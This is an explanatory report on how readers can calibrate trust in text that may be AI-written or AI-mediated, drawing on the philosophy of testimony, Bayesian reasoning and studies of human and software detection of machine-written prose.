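# How to calibrate trust in AI-written and AI-mediated text when authorship cannot be checked

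## What is calibrated trust, and what changes when authorship cannot be checked?

Calibrated trust is confidence in a source that matches how often the source is right on the kind of question at hand. For example, a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten such days. Readers make similar judgements about texts, mostly without numbers, and have usually relied on knowing something about the writer. That knowledge has become harder to get since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from vast quantities of text how to produce more of it) came into general use. A given page may now come from a person, a machine, or both, and readers often cannot find out which with reasonable effort. In this report, "unverifiable authorship" refers to that condition.

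A woman who has just started taking a blood-pressure drug finds an online article warning that grapefruit juice can make the drug dangerously strong. She does not recognise the name in the byline. Before acting on the warning, she wants to know whether the writer understood the pharmacology and was trying to tell the truth. Until recently, she could at least assume that the person named had written the sentences. Now the article may be AI-written, meaning that a model produced the wording with little or no human revision. It may instead be AI-mediated, meaning that a person presents it as their own but a model drafted, rewrote, translated or summarised it.

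Both possibilities are plausible. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial detector over 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged about 9% of all the articles, and 11.7% of those on health, as partly or wholly AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled more than five million pages from across the web and estimated that about 24% contained text generated or edited by a model in August 2026. The share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

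Other methods give different totals. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for false alarms and misses. Both totals include a lot of old material. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third.

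AI-written text is also more common on some sites than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the most obscure, and Bestvater and colleagues put it at around 1% at American university and government addresses. It is therefore especially risky to assume that a human wrote an article with an unfamiliar byline on a little-known health site.

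### What a reader depends on

Philosophers use *testimony* to mean people telling others that something is so, considered as a source of belief. An old weakness of testimony is that hearers depend on the reliability and sincerity of other people, often strangers, instead of checking the report themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability problem. A trustworthy teller needs both competence and sincerity, and a person can have one without the other. A pharmacist who misreads a table is sincere but wrong, while a supplement seller may know the pharmacology and misstate it to make a sale.

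People hold nearly all their beliefs on this basis, according to Hardwig (1985), whose *Epistemic Dependence* remains the standard statement of the point. Hardwig's layperson has not done the research behind a belief, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. But the layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reason for the belief. Hardwig held that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational, since otherwise a culture's members would become less rational the more their culture knew. Experts are in the same position. One of his examples is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

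Hardwig left laypeople two ways to check an expert. One is to ask other experts about the expert, as a patient asks a family doctor which cardiologist to see. The other is to refuse to defer for reasons personal to the expert, such as having a stake in the answer or covering for colleagues. He noted that such objections count for more coming from laypeople than from peers, who can test the argument themselves. Both checks require an identifiable expert. Hardwig conceded that when a person cannot find out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible". He thought this happened only sometimes, because people can usually find someone better informed.

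When authorship cannot be checked, this happens all the time, though in a limited way. The woman with the new prescription has lost a reason to defer to this particular article, but she can still defer to someone else as easily as before, for example by calling a pharmacist.

### Trusting and relying

People say they trust their doctors and also that they trust their brakes. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that these are different attitudes, and Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates her distinction with a colleague who walks past an office door every day at 11:55. A lecturer who uses the footsteps as a signal to leave for class merely relies on the colleague, and can be disappointed if no one passes. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer would have trusted the colleague, and failing to knock would be a betrayal. Baier thought trust involves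 counting on another person's goodwill. That part of her account has lost support, partly because Onora O'Neill replied that patients may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill, but most later accounts keep the contrast between betrayal and disappointment.

Pritchard (2026) describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits the work in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. A client who knows both facts can reasonably rely on the tax return without trusting the adviser. The example matters for texts of doubtful origin because it shows how a check by someone else can make up for a virtue the source lacks.

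Nguyen argues that we can trust things as well as people. To trust an informational source on some topic is to have an attitude of not questioning what it delivers on that topic. An experienced climber trusts a rope when they no longer think about whether it will hold. A novice who still questions the rope relies on it just as heavily but does not yet trust it. Trust combines a disposition to accept what the source delivers with a disposition to set aside doubts about accepting it, though strong enough reasons can still override it. Nguyen thinks that people with limited time and attention cannot do without such trust, but that granting it too readily is gullible. In Nguyen's view, this trust is both useful and dangerous because it saves effort by removing checks.

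Nguyen's account of trust is compatible with calibration if calibration governs the decision to stop checking a source and the later decision to start again. The two seem to conflict because a calibrated reader tracks how often a source is right, while Nguyen's truster has stopped checking. But Nguyen allows that questioning may come before trust, and that a person can keep studying a source's general reliability while accepting its particular reports. A memory researcher, for example, still relies on her own memory of when her dentist appointment is. In the phrase "calibrated trust", the word "trust" applies to both people and things, and its meaning is closer to well-measured reliance than to trust in Baier's sense.

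### Reasons first, or belief by default

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a reader with no record to go on may believe what she reads. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) gives the position two conditions: the hearer has positive reasons from outside testimony, such as perception or past experience, for thinking the speaker reliable, and has no further evidence that the report is false or improbable. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right, like memory and eyesight. They hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a *defeater*, information that removes or weakens the reason for believing.

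Those who demand independent grounds can object that belief by default seems to excuse credulity. The other side can object that their demand seems impossible to meet, for roughly the reason Hardwig gives. Almost nobody has verified the reliability of more than a handful of the sources they depend on, and much of what they know about those sources came from other people.

Both positions face a problem when readers cannot check who wrote a text. A reductionist wants the source's track record, but the reader does not know whose record to consult, though she may know something about the website. An anti-reductionist trusts by default unless there is a defeater, a reason for doubt that overrides the default, and must decide whether merely knowing that a quarter of web pages contain machine-made text counts as one. If it does, the default lapses across much of the web. If it does not, readers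 keep trusting as before, in conditions very unlike those that made default trust sensible.

Simion and Willard-Kyle offer a narrower default that may work better. They argue that people are entitled to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires that person to do it, unless there is reason not to. A newspaper reporter works under a norm of accuracy, so on this view readers may start by trusting the reporter. When a page is unsigned, it is unclear whether such a norm applies to anyone.

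### Calibration in numbers

The dispute is about where belief may start, not how strong it should be. To see how strength can be calibrated, suppose a health website has published 100 warnings about drug interactions and 80 of them are true. A reader who gives each warning 80% confidence is calibrated, while 95% would be too much trust and 65% too little.

A common way to score such readers is to take the gap between their confidence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), square it, and average over all the claims. The calibrated reader scores 0.16, where lower is better. The other two both score 0.1825. For a source that is right with frequency *r* and a reader with steady confidence *c*, the average works out as

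*r*(1 − *r*) + (*c* − *r*)²

The first term comes from the source's own mistakes. The second comes from the reader, and because it is squared, trusting too little (*c* below *r*) increases it as much as trusting too much (*c* above *r*) by the same amount.

In daily life, however, the two miscalibrated readers' mistakes have different consequences. If both act on a warning only when they are at least 75% sure, the wary reader ignores all 100 warnings and misses 80 real interactions, while the trusting reader gives up grapefruit unnecessarily 20 times. The wary reader clearly does worse here, but if the claims were about miracle cures, the trusting reader might well do worse.

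A reader who gives each of 100 warnings an 80% chance of being right can be well calibrated and still not know which 20 are wrong. Telling them apart is a further skill, called discrimination. Calibration also doesn't settle what to do. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump, and argues that it is reliable but not trustworthy, because it could so easily have failed each time it opened. A skydiver could be perfectly calibrated about that parachute and still refuse to jump, partly because of the fragility Pritchard describes and partly, surely, because a failure could be fatal.

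The figure of 80% is also an average over many claims, and a particular claim may be likelier or less likely than most. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, handles this most simply in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the article's warning. Suppose the woman initially put the chance that her drug reacts with grapefruit at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A careful site might carry the warning for 80% of the drugs that do react and 10% of those that do not. The ratio is then 8, so her odds become 8 to 4 and her confidence should rise to about 67%. A careless site could publish the same article word for word, but if it pastes the warning onto every drug page to attract searches,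 the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%.

Incompetence and insincerity enter this calculation at the same point, because either can produce the warning when it is false. The calculation also bears on Hardwig's claim that an expert's word gives a layperson good reason to believe something without giving any evidence for it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that a layperson's good reason to believe in the expert's reasons is itself evidence. Almassi is right in the Bayesian sense, since anything with a likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence. Hardwig had foreseen this objection and thought most of his case would survive it, provided one grants that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

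Readers who cannot check authorship lose the means of estimating the ratio. Suppose a retired pharmacist wrote the site's first 100 warnings and a model has written everything since the spring. The old figure of 80% may now be too high or too low, and the page may show no sign of the change.

### Three situations

Readers meet this difficulty in three forms, which call for different questions.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows what produced the answer. Whether the answer counts as testimony is disputed, but people can measure the system's accuracy, and the user can compare its past answers with what turned out to be true. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's idea of dependence to such systems and propose that trust in them should rest on properties that outsiders can verify, beginning with demonstrable competence.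 However, the product may change while its name stays the same. Nguyen makes the same point about Google's search engine, whose workings can change without its users knowing.

Text published under a person's name is harder to judge when a model may have written it. The name still identifies someone whom readers can question, praise or sue, but it no longer shows that this person's knowledge went into the sentences. The byline is the same whether a cardiologist dictated notes to a model and corrected every line or signed a draft without reading it. Articles seldom disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues examined by hand 200 newspaper articles that an AI detector had flagged, and seven acknowledged the use of AI. Readers can't rely on an author's eminence either. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces, compared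 with 0.7% of news articles, and the flagged pieces included some by senators and Nobel laureates.

Some text has no known origin, such as a forwarded message or an unsigned advice page. The reader cannot assess the author's competence or motives, and has only the claim itself, the place where it appeared and whatever she can check elsewhere. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, proposes a measure called "authorship entropy", which describes how spread out a reader's probabilities are across the possible authors of a text. The entropy is zero when she is certain who wrote the text, and one bit when she is evenly split between one person and one model. Srivastava argues that accountability weakens as authorship entropy rises, because nobody can assign responsibility to an author they cannot identify.

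The measure has no bearing on whether the text is true, and not knowing who wrote a text is a different problem from being unable to check its claims. A reader can check the timetable to verify an anonymous note that the last train leaves at 11:14. A famous diplomat's account of a private conversation with a minister who has since died has a known author, but no reader can verify it. A pharmacist can confirm the grapefruit warning in a minute, and for claims like that it hardly matters who the author is. Authorship matters much more when both problems occur together. If an unsigned post describes how the same drug ruined the writer's sleep for a year, the reader can neither question the writer nor look the claim up.

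## Can readers or software tell whether a machine wrote a text?

Early experiments suggested that readers do little better than chance when they try to tell from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it. Before ChatGPT's release, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, reported six experiments in which 4,600 people judged job, dating and holiday-rental profiles. Some profiles came from real websites and the rest from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for right answers made no real difference, and neither did telling them after each judgement whether they had been right.

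Participants still agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, because they relied on the same misleading cues. Many took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, although mistakes pointed slightly towards a human writer. Long words and unusual word pairs also made them suspicious, but were more common in human profiles. They took talk of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, but neither helped to predict who wrote a profile. They correctly associated nonsense and repetition with machines, and someone who used only those two cues would have been right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues also selected machine-written profiles that the misleading cues would make seem human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

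Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that readers who often used chatbots for writing or editing were far better at spotting machine-written articles than readers who never used them for writing. They paired human-written newspaper and magazine articles with machine-written ones of similar length under the same titles. The four readers who never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their own confidence at 4 out of 5. The five frequent users flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 4% of the human ones. Those five judged 300 articles in all, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

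Individually, the five were less reliable, and someone reading alone has no colleagues to outvote their mistakes. One of the five caught only 5 of the 30 unaltered articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. Another wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in one batch.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from practice. Few people had seen much machine-written text in 2022, and a few minutes of feedback could not make up for that. By 2025, regular users had learned to recognise the style of the popular chatbots. The experts in the later study cited favourite words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely upbeat conclusions, while the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. The texts also differed. An article usually gives a reader more evidence than a profile does, and Jakesch and colleagues had trained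 their models specifically to write profiles, which may have left fewer mannerisms to notice. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of their experts because they resembled an early participant who had done very well. Their results therefore show how accurate practised readers can be, and most readers are surely less accurate.

Studies published in 2026 mostly fit this reading. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, gave 500 texts in ten genres to 214 people, who were right about 59% of the time. They hardly improved during the study, so if practice helps, it takes more than one study's worth. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested how well people can do at best, and 19 annotators working across nine languages averaged 87.6%. The main differences they found between human and machine text were in concreteness, cultural nuance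 and variety. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people cannot, based on 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. That result deserves less weight because about 98% of the items were machine-written, which left few human ones for comparison.

It is still unclear how well readers can recognise text from the latest models. Loth and colleagues used no model newer than GPT-4o, released in 2024, and studies published in May and July could not include models released since. The closest thing to a field test is *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), in which raters looked for machine-written answers to an online survey. Their suspicions largely agreed with the researchers' other signs of AI use. The paper attributes this mainly to respondents not trying to hide their AI use, and recommends human judgement as a rough guide "if only for the moment".

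### What software can do

Detection software scores each text and flags any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the software flags.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on matching passages from four 2025 models. On medium and long passages, Pangram, the commercial detector behind the newspaper figures in the previous section, almost never labeled human text as AI-written or AI text as human. An older open-source detector did little better than chance.

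Pangram has since kept up with newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested it in June 2026 on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram caught all 297 passages that the models wrote from simple prompts and flagged none of the 495 human ones. When the models imitated a particular author, it missed 10% of the passages, including a quarter of the scientific ones. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram on 20,100 older web pages to check their own estimates. It flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In languages other than English, Pangram caught only 71% of the machine-written texts in the team's benchmark.

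Readers may no longer need special software to tell whether a machine wrote a text. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. Many people mocked the magazine, which would have been reasonable a year or two earlier. When Russell and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025, it caught 71% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 7% of human ones. But in *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the best general-purpose models now match the specialized detector Pangram. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of wholly machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. One of the paper's co-authors works for Pangram's maker, but the results don't favor the company, since checking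 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and would cost $376 with Pangram at list price.

### Why the tests disagree

The results of two other studies from the summer of 2026 seem much less encouraging. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small open models rewrite 1,800 human texts and write new ones on the same topics. They then ran five freely available detectors, with thresholds set to allow 1% false positives. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had a model polish each abstract and write another from the article alone.

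| Study | Detector | Human text flagged | Machine-written text flagged | Human text rewritten by a model, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% | 79% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% (2013–15) | 97% | 64–80% |
| Perrone and Romano | FastDetectGPT | 1% (fixed) | 91% | 31% |
| Perrone and Romano | Binoculars | 1% (fixed) | 94% | 15% |

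All these studies agree about text that a model wrote from scratch. Every detector in the table catches more than 90% of it, including Pangram in the paper whose title announces that detection fails. (Perrone and Romano's other three detectors did worse.)

The results differ widely for human text that a model has rewritten, partly because of the choice of tools. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found in *Detecting the Machine* that open detectors can be nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on but get worse on new subjects. We can therefore infer little about commercial detectors from Perrone and Romano's figures. The figures do show that a second pass through a model isn't enough to hide a text's origin. When the same model rewrote its own output, FastDetectGPT still caught 78% of it and Binoculars 83%. The detectors had trouble mostly with rewrites of text that a human had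 written.

The studies also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Perrone and Romano count it as a miss when a detector passes a human text that AI has rewritten. Karr and colleagues treat flagging such a text as a false accusation that endangers honest writers, since some institutions allow students to polish their prose with AI. No detector could therefore do well in both studies.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25 and that GPTZero, another detector, flagged 8.9%. These would be high false positive rates if people had written all those abstracts unaided, but nobody knows whether they did. At the same threshold, neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. If academic prose alone triggered the detectors, they should have flagged some of those too.

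The same reasoning applies to the differences between fields. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, but none of the older abstracts in either field. The most likely explanation is that many recent authors had AI help, and Karr and colleagues avoid calling these flags false positives. These data also cannot rule out that people who read a lot of machine-written prose have started to write like it, which would raise the flag rate even if nobody used a model.

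The true authorship of texts collected outside experiments is usually unknown, and even good detectors disagree about some of them. In the newspaper study, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had passed. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human-written and flagged 10 of the second. Estimates of newspapers' AI use therefore depend partly on the detector used.

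Many detectors, including commercial ones, also fail when AI text has been rewritten to disguise it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a writer with a reason to hide AI use didn't use it.

### Is there a limit in principle?

Detectors could do well today and still fail later, if models come to write exactly as people do. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do, whatever its design:

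AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. TV (total variation distance) is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine-written text is in the set and the probability that a human-written one is. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

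The bound follows from these definitions. A detector flags some set of texts, and the probability that a machine's text falls in that set can exceed the probability that a person's does by at most TV. The detection rate can therefore be no higher than the false positive rate plus TV. Capping this limit at 100% and averaging it over all false positive rates from 0 to 100% gives the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. If the TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, barely better than guessing. At that TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts could catch at most 11% of machine-written ones.

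Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that TV shrinks as models improve. Their evidence came from an artificial toy language and from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and they acknowledged that nobody can measure TV directly for real text. Later detection results do give a rough lower bound. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine-written text while flagging 0.01% of human text, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts.

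Although models have improved enormously since GPT-2, their ordinary prose is still easy to tell from human prose. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be helpful rather than to write like a randomly chosen person. The theorem matters more when a model imitates a particular writer, because the relevant distance is then between that writer and the imitation. Epoch AI's detectors missed more text of this kind.

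Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV rules out reliable detection only from a single short sample. Suppose someone wants to know whether a social media account is a bot. Each post might carry only a faint trace of its origin, but the traces add up. As long as the two sources are not identical, the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to

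(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 per post and a target AUROC of 0.95, detection takes about 300 posts, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. Halving the TV quadruples the number. Longer texts also help, because each further sentence adds evidence.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different readers. A platform with years of posts from one account can use the second result if the same source wrote them all. A person with one forwarded message has only a single short sample, which is closer to the situation Sadasivan and colleagues describe.

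### How much a flag proves

Most of a good detector's flags can be wrong if few of the texts it checks are machine-written. For example, a detector might catch 92% of machine-written texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, it flags 92 of those and 9 of the 900 human texts, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 10 are machine-written, it flags about 9 of those and about 10 human texts, so only 48% of its flags are right.

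In the previous section's terms, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 92. It raises the odds that a machine wrote the text from 1 to 9 to about 10 to 1, but if the odds start at 1 to 99, it raises them only to slightly less than even. The second case is realistic, since Pew's figure for American university and government pages was roughly 1%.

The false positive rate matters most. With the 97% detection rate and 0.01% false positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 99% of flags would be right even if only 1% of texts were machine-written. But establishing a false positive rate that low requires testing many human texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, which would not be surprising even if the true rate were 1%. A teacher who checks 2,000 honest essays a year would falsely accuse about 20 students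 at a rate of 1%, and probably none at 0.01%.

The false positive rate also depends on how the user reads the verdict. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted as positive. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts also counted and the required confidence was lower.

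### When a person and a model both wrote it

Many texts are partly human and partly machine-written, so whether a machine wrote them has no yes-or-no answer. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, from its prose. Either can come from a person or a model. Someone may have a model write up her own argument, or she may put a model's argument in her own words.

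Detectors are weaker when a text combines human and machine work. In a sample of 860 documents, the leading closed models recognised machine prose in 77% to 81% of the texts where a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, compared with at least 95% where the ideas were also the model's. Most did even worse at detecting machine ideas in human prose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 caught 98% of these cases, but the other five caught between 30% and 80%.

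Some misses result from how researchers label the texts. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as machine prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the changes exceed a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on such texts. Perrone and Romano describe work by Dycke and colleagues that makes the labelling rule explicit by setting a minimum share of machine-produced words for a document to count as "AI". One dataset may set this share near zero and another at half, so they can label the same essay differently without either being wrong.

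Jabarian and Imas ask at what stage of writing the use of a model should count, and note that correcting grammar, rephrasing a non-native speaker's draft and composing the whole text may call for different responses. A detector's score cannot settle this. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) accepts that the detector Pangram is highly accurate on benchmarks, but argues that what its scores indicate about a text's origin depends on context. Pangram's documentation, for example, excludes machine translations from the tool's intended use.

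Suppose a pharmacist wrote notes for the grapefruit warning and a model turned them into paragraphs. A good detector would probably flag the page. The owner of another health site, who knows no pharmacology, might ask a chatbot for drug warnings and write them up in his own words. The same detector would correctly classify his page as human prose.

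## Does a text need an author to give a reason for belief?

The pharmacist's warning deserves more confidence than the site owner's, although a model worded the first and a person worded the second. The person who knows something may not be the one who puts it into words. Philosophers disagree about whether a text needs anyone behind it to give a reader a reason for belief. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "author", which can mean whoever composed the sentences or whoever answers for them. A speechwriter may compose every word of a minister's statement, but the minister is the one who asserts it to the public.

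### Taking someone's word

In 1946 the philosopher J. L. Austin compared telling with promising. Someone who says "I know" gives the hearer a right to repeat the claim, and a speaker who says it lightly may be "responsible for getting you into trouble". *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) defends Austin's remark with an example. A man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he has no doubts about her watch but still doesn't treat her words as a reason to think it is noon, he slights her. He would not necessarily slight her by responding the same way if he had only overheard her telling someone else.

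Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason for belief just by recognising this intention. She also becomes answerable to him in particular, so he can complain that she misled him if she turns out to have no grounds.

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, similarly holds that a speaker makes her words a reason for belief by openly assuming responsibility for their truth. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, sets out Moran's case against the rival idea that telling is just evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

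1. If we learn that someone left a footprint on purpose, to make us believe something, it stops being good evidence.
2. People who tell us things are trying, on purpose, to influence what we believe.
3. So if telling gave us only evidence, we ought to discount it.
4. We are right not to discount it, so telling must give us a reason of another kind, which is the speaker's assurance.

Graham rejects the first step. A footprint planted to frame an innocent person is bad evidence, but people also leave evidence on purpose to be helpful. Hikers pile up stones to mark a path, for example, and the stones are better evidence of the route because someone put them there deliberately.

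Graham adds that an assurance is itself evidence, though of a distinctive kind. A hearer can reason that the speaker probably has good grounds, because otherwise she would hardly have given him a right to complain. An onlooker can reason the same way, just as everyone on the road can expect the threat of a fine to slow most drivers, though only the police can issue fines. Moran accepts that an overhearer gets the same reason as the person addressed, while Hinchman thinks only the addressee gets the special reason.

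Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* challenges the comparison with promising by pointing out that a careless promise binds as firmly as a careful one, whereas a careless assurance gives the hearer no good reason to believe anything. Moran allows for this by separating whether the speaker's words are a reason, which her assurance settles, from whether they are a good reason, which depends partly on her sincerity and care. Schmitt still objects that an assurance alone may give the hearer a practical reason to trust the speaker, but not a reason that bears on whether the claim is true. This objection is hard to answer without Graham's inference, which works only where people who vouch for falsehoods tend to suffer for it.

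### Can a machine tell anyone anything?

A language model does not obviously invite trust or accept responsibility. In *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls the output of Siri, satnavs and ChatGPT fake testimony. In her view, it imitates an intentional act of communication but is not one. She treats it as a further question whether this difference affects how such output can spread information.

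She had given part of an answer in 2015, when she discussed automated announcements of train times. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that she held that a passenger who learns a machine produced the announcement can have as good grounds as before for believing it. Unlike a fake banknote, which is worthless, a fake announcement may still direct the passenger to the right platform.

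Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and to acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, has not really made the claim. From there the argument has four steps:

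1. Only someone who can be responsible for a claim can assert it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and their output is not testimony.
4. So their output alone gives no reason for belief, and is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the second step by arguing that talk of remorse and punishment makes no sense for something without an expressive face and body. They admit that this is controversial, but most writers on AI ethics accept the step for one reason or another. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4, as their own best example shows. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He grants that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the squawk reliably occurs when something red is present.

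Sparrow and Flenady reply that the parrot's squawk supports fewer inferences than a human report would. A person who calls something red is also committed to its being coloured and not green, while the parrot is committed to nothing. But a listener who has concluded that the thing is red can infer for herself that it is coloured and not green, and lacks only a speaker who would have to defend the claim.

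Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person may watch a machine's output over time, conclude that it tracks something real, and form beliefs on that basis, provided that she takes responsibility for doing so. She does not have to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgement others respect has found it reliable. If the machine fails, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it will not justify the belief. The testimony gap is therefore a real gap in who answers for a claim, but it does not show that output no one vouches for has no bearing on the truth.

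In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer TsviBT (2025) argues that readers care mainly about the thinking behind the words. They want to ask follow-up questions, see how an idea develops and keep track of who has been right before. TsviBT therefore rejects the idea that text "screens off" thought, which would mean that two identical texts should affect a reader identically, whatever their writers were thinking. The essay concludes that people should not post machine-written text as though someone had written it, because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

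TsviBT is right that a text's origin still matters once we have read the text. The same grapefruit warning deserved more weight on the careful health site than on the careless one. This shows that the process behind a text matters, but not that the process has to be a mind. A reading of 26°C is better evidence of the temperature from a working thermometer than from a stuck one, though neither has a mind.

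TsviBT's 2025 claim that no investigation goes on behind AI-written text is also out of date, because AI agents now routinely search for sources, run tests and correct their drafts. No such improvement affects TsviBT's argument that, even if models turn out to have minds, what they write is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

### Learning from words

Jennifer Lackey holds that hearers learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. Her best-known case is Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils seem to learn facts about evolution from her. In another case, a brain injury makes a woman mistake each kind of wild animal for another, and she also lies about what she thinks she has seen. The two faults cancel out so regularly that when she says "deer", there is a deer.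 In a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) thinks she shows that people can learn from speakers who don't believe what they say, as long as what they say is reliable.

The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony record a reply to Stella's case from defenders of the traditional view. Stella may not know that evolution happened, but the biologists whose books she read presumably do, and her pupils' knowledge comes from them. The same reply would cover a chatbot that repeats a well-known finding about grapefruit, since the finding in its training data came originally from pharmacologists. It would not obviously cover a conclusion that a model reached and no person had known before. Lackey and others answer that hearers can gain knowledge even when nobody earlier in the chain of testimony had it.

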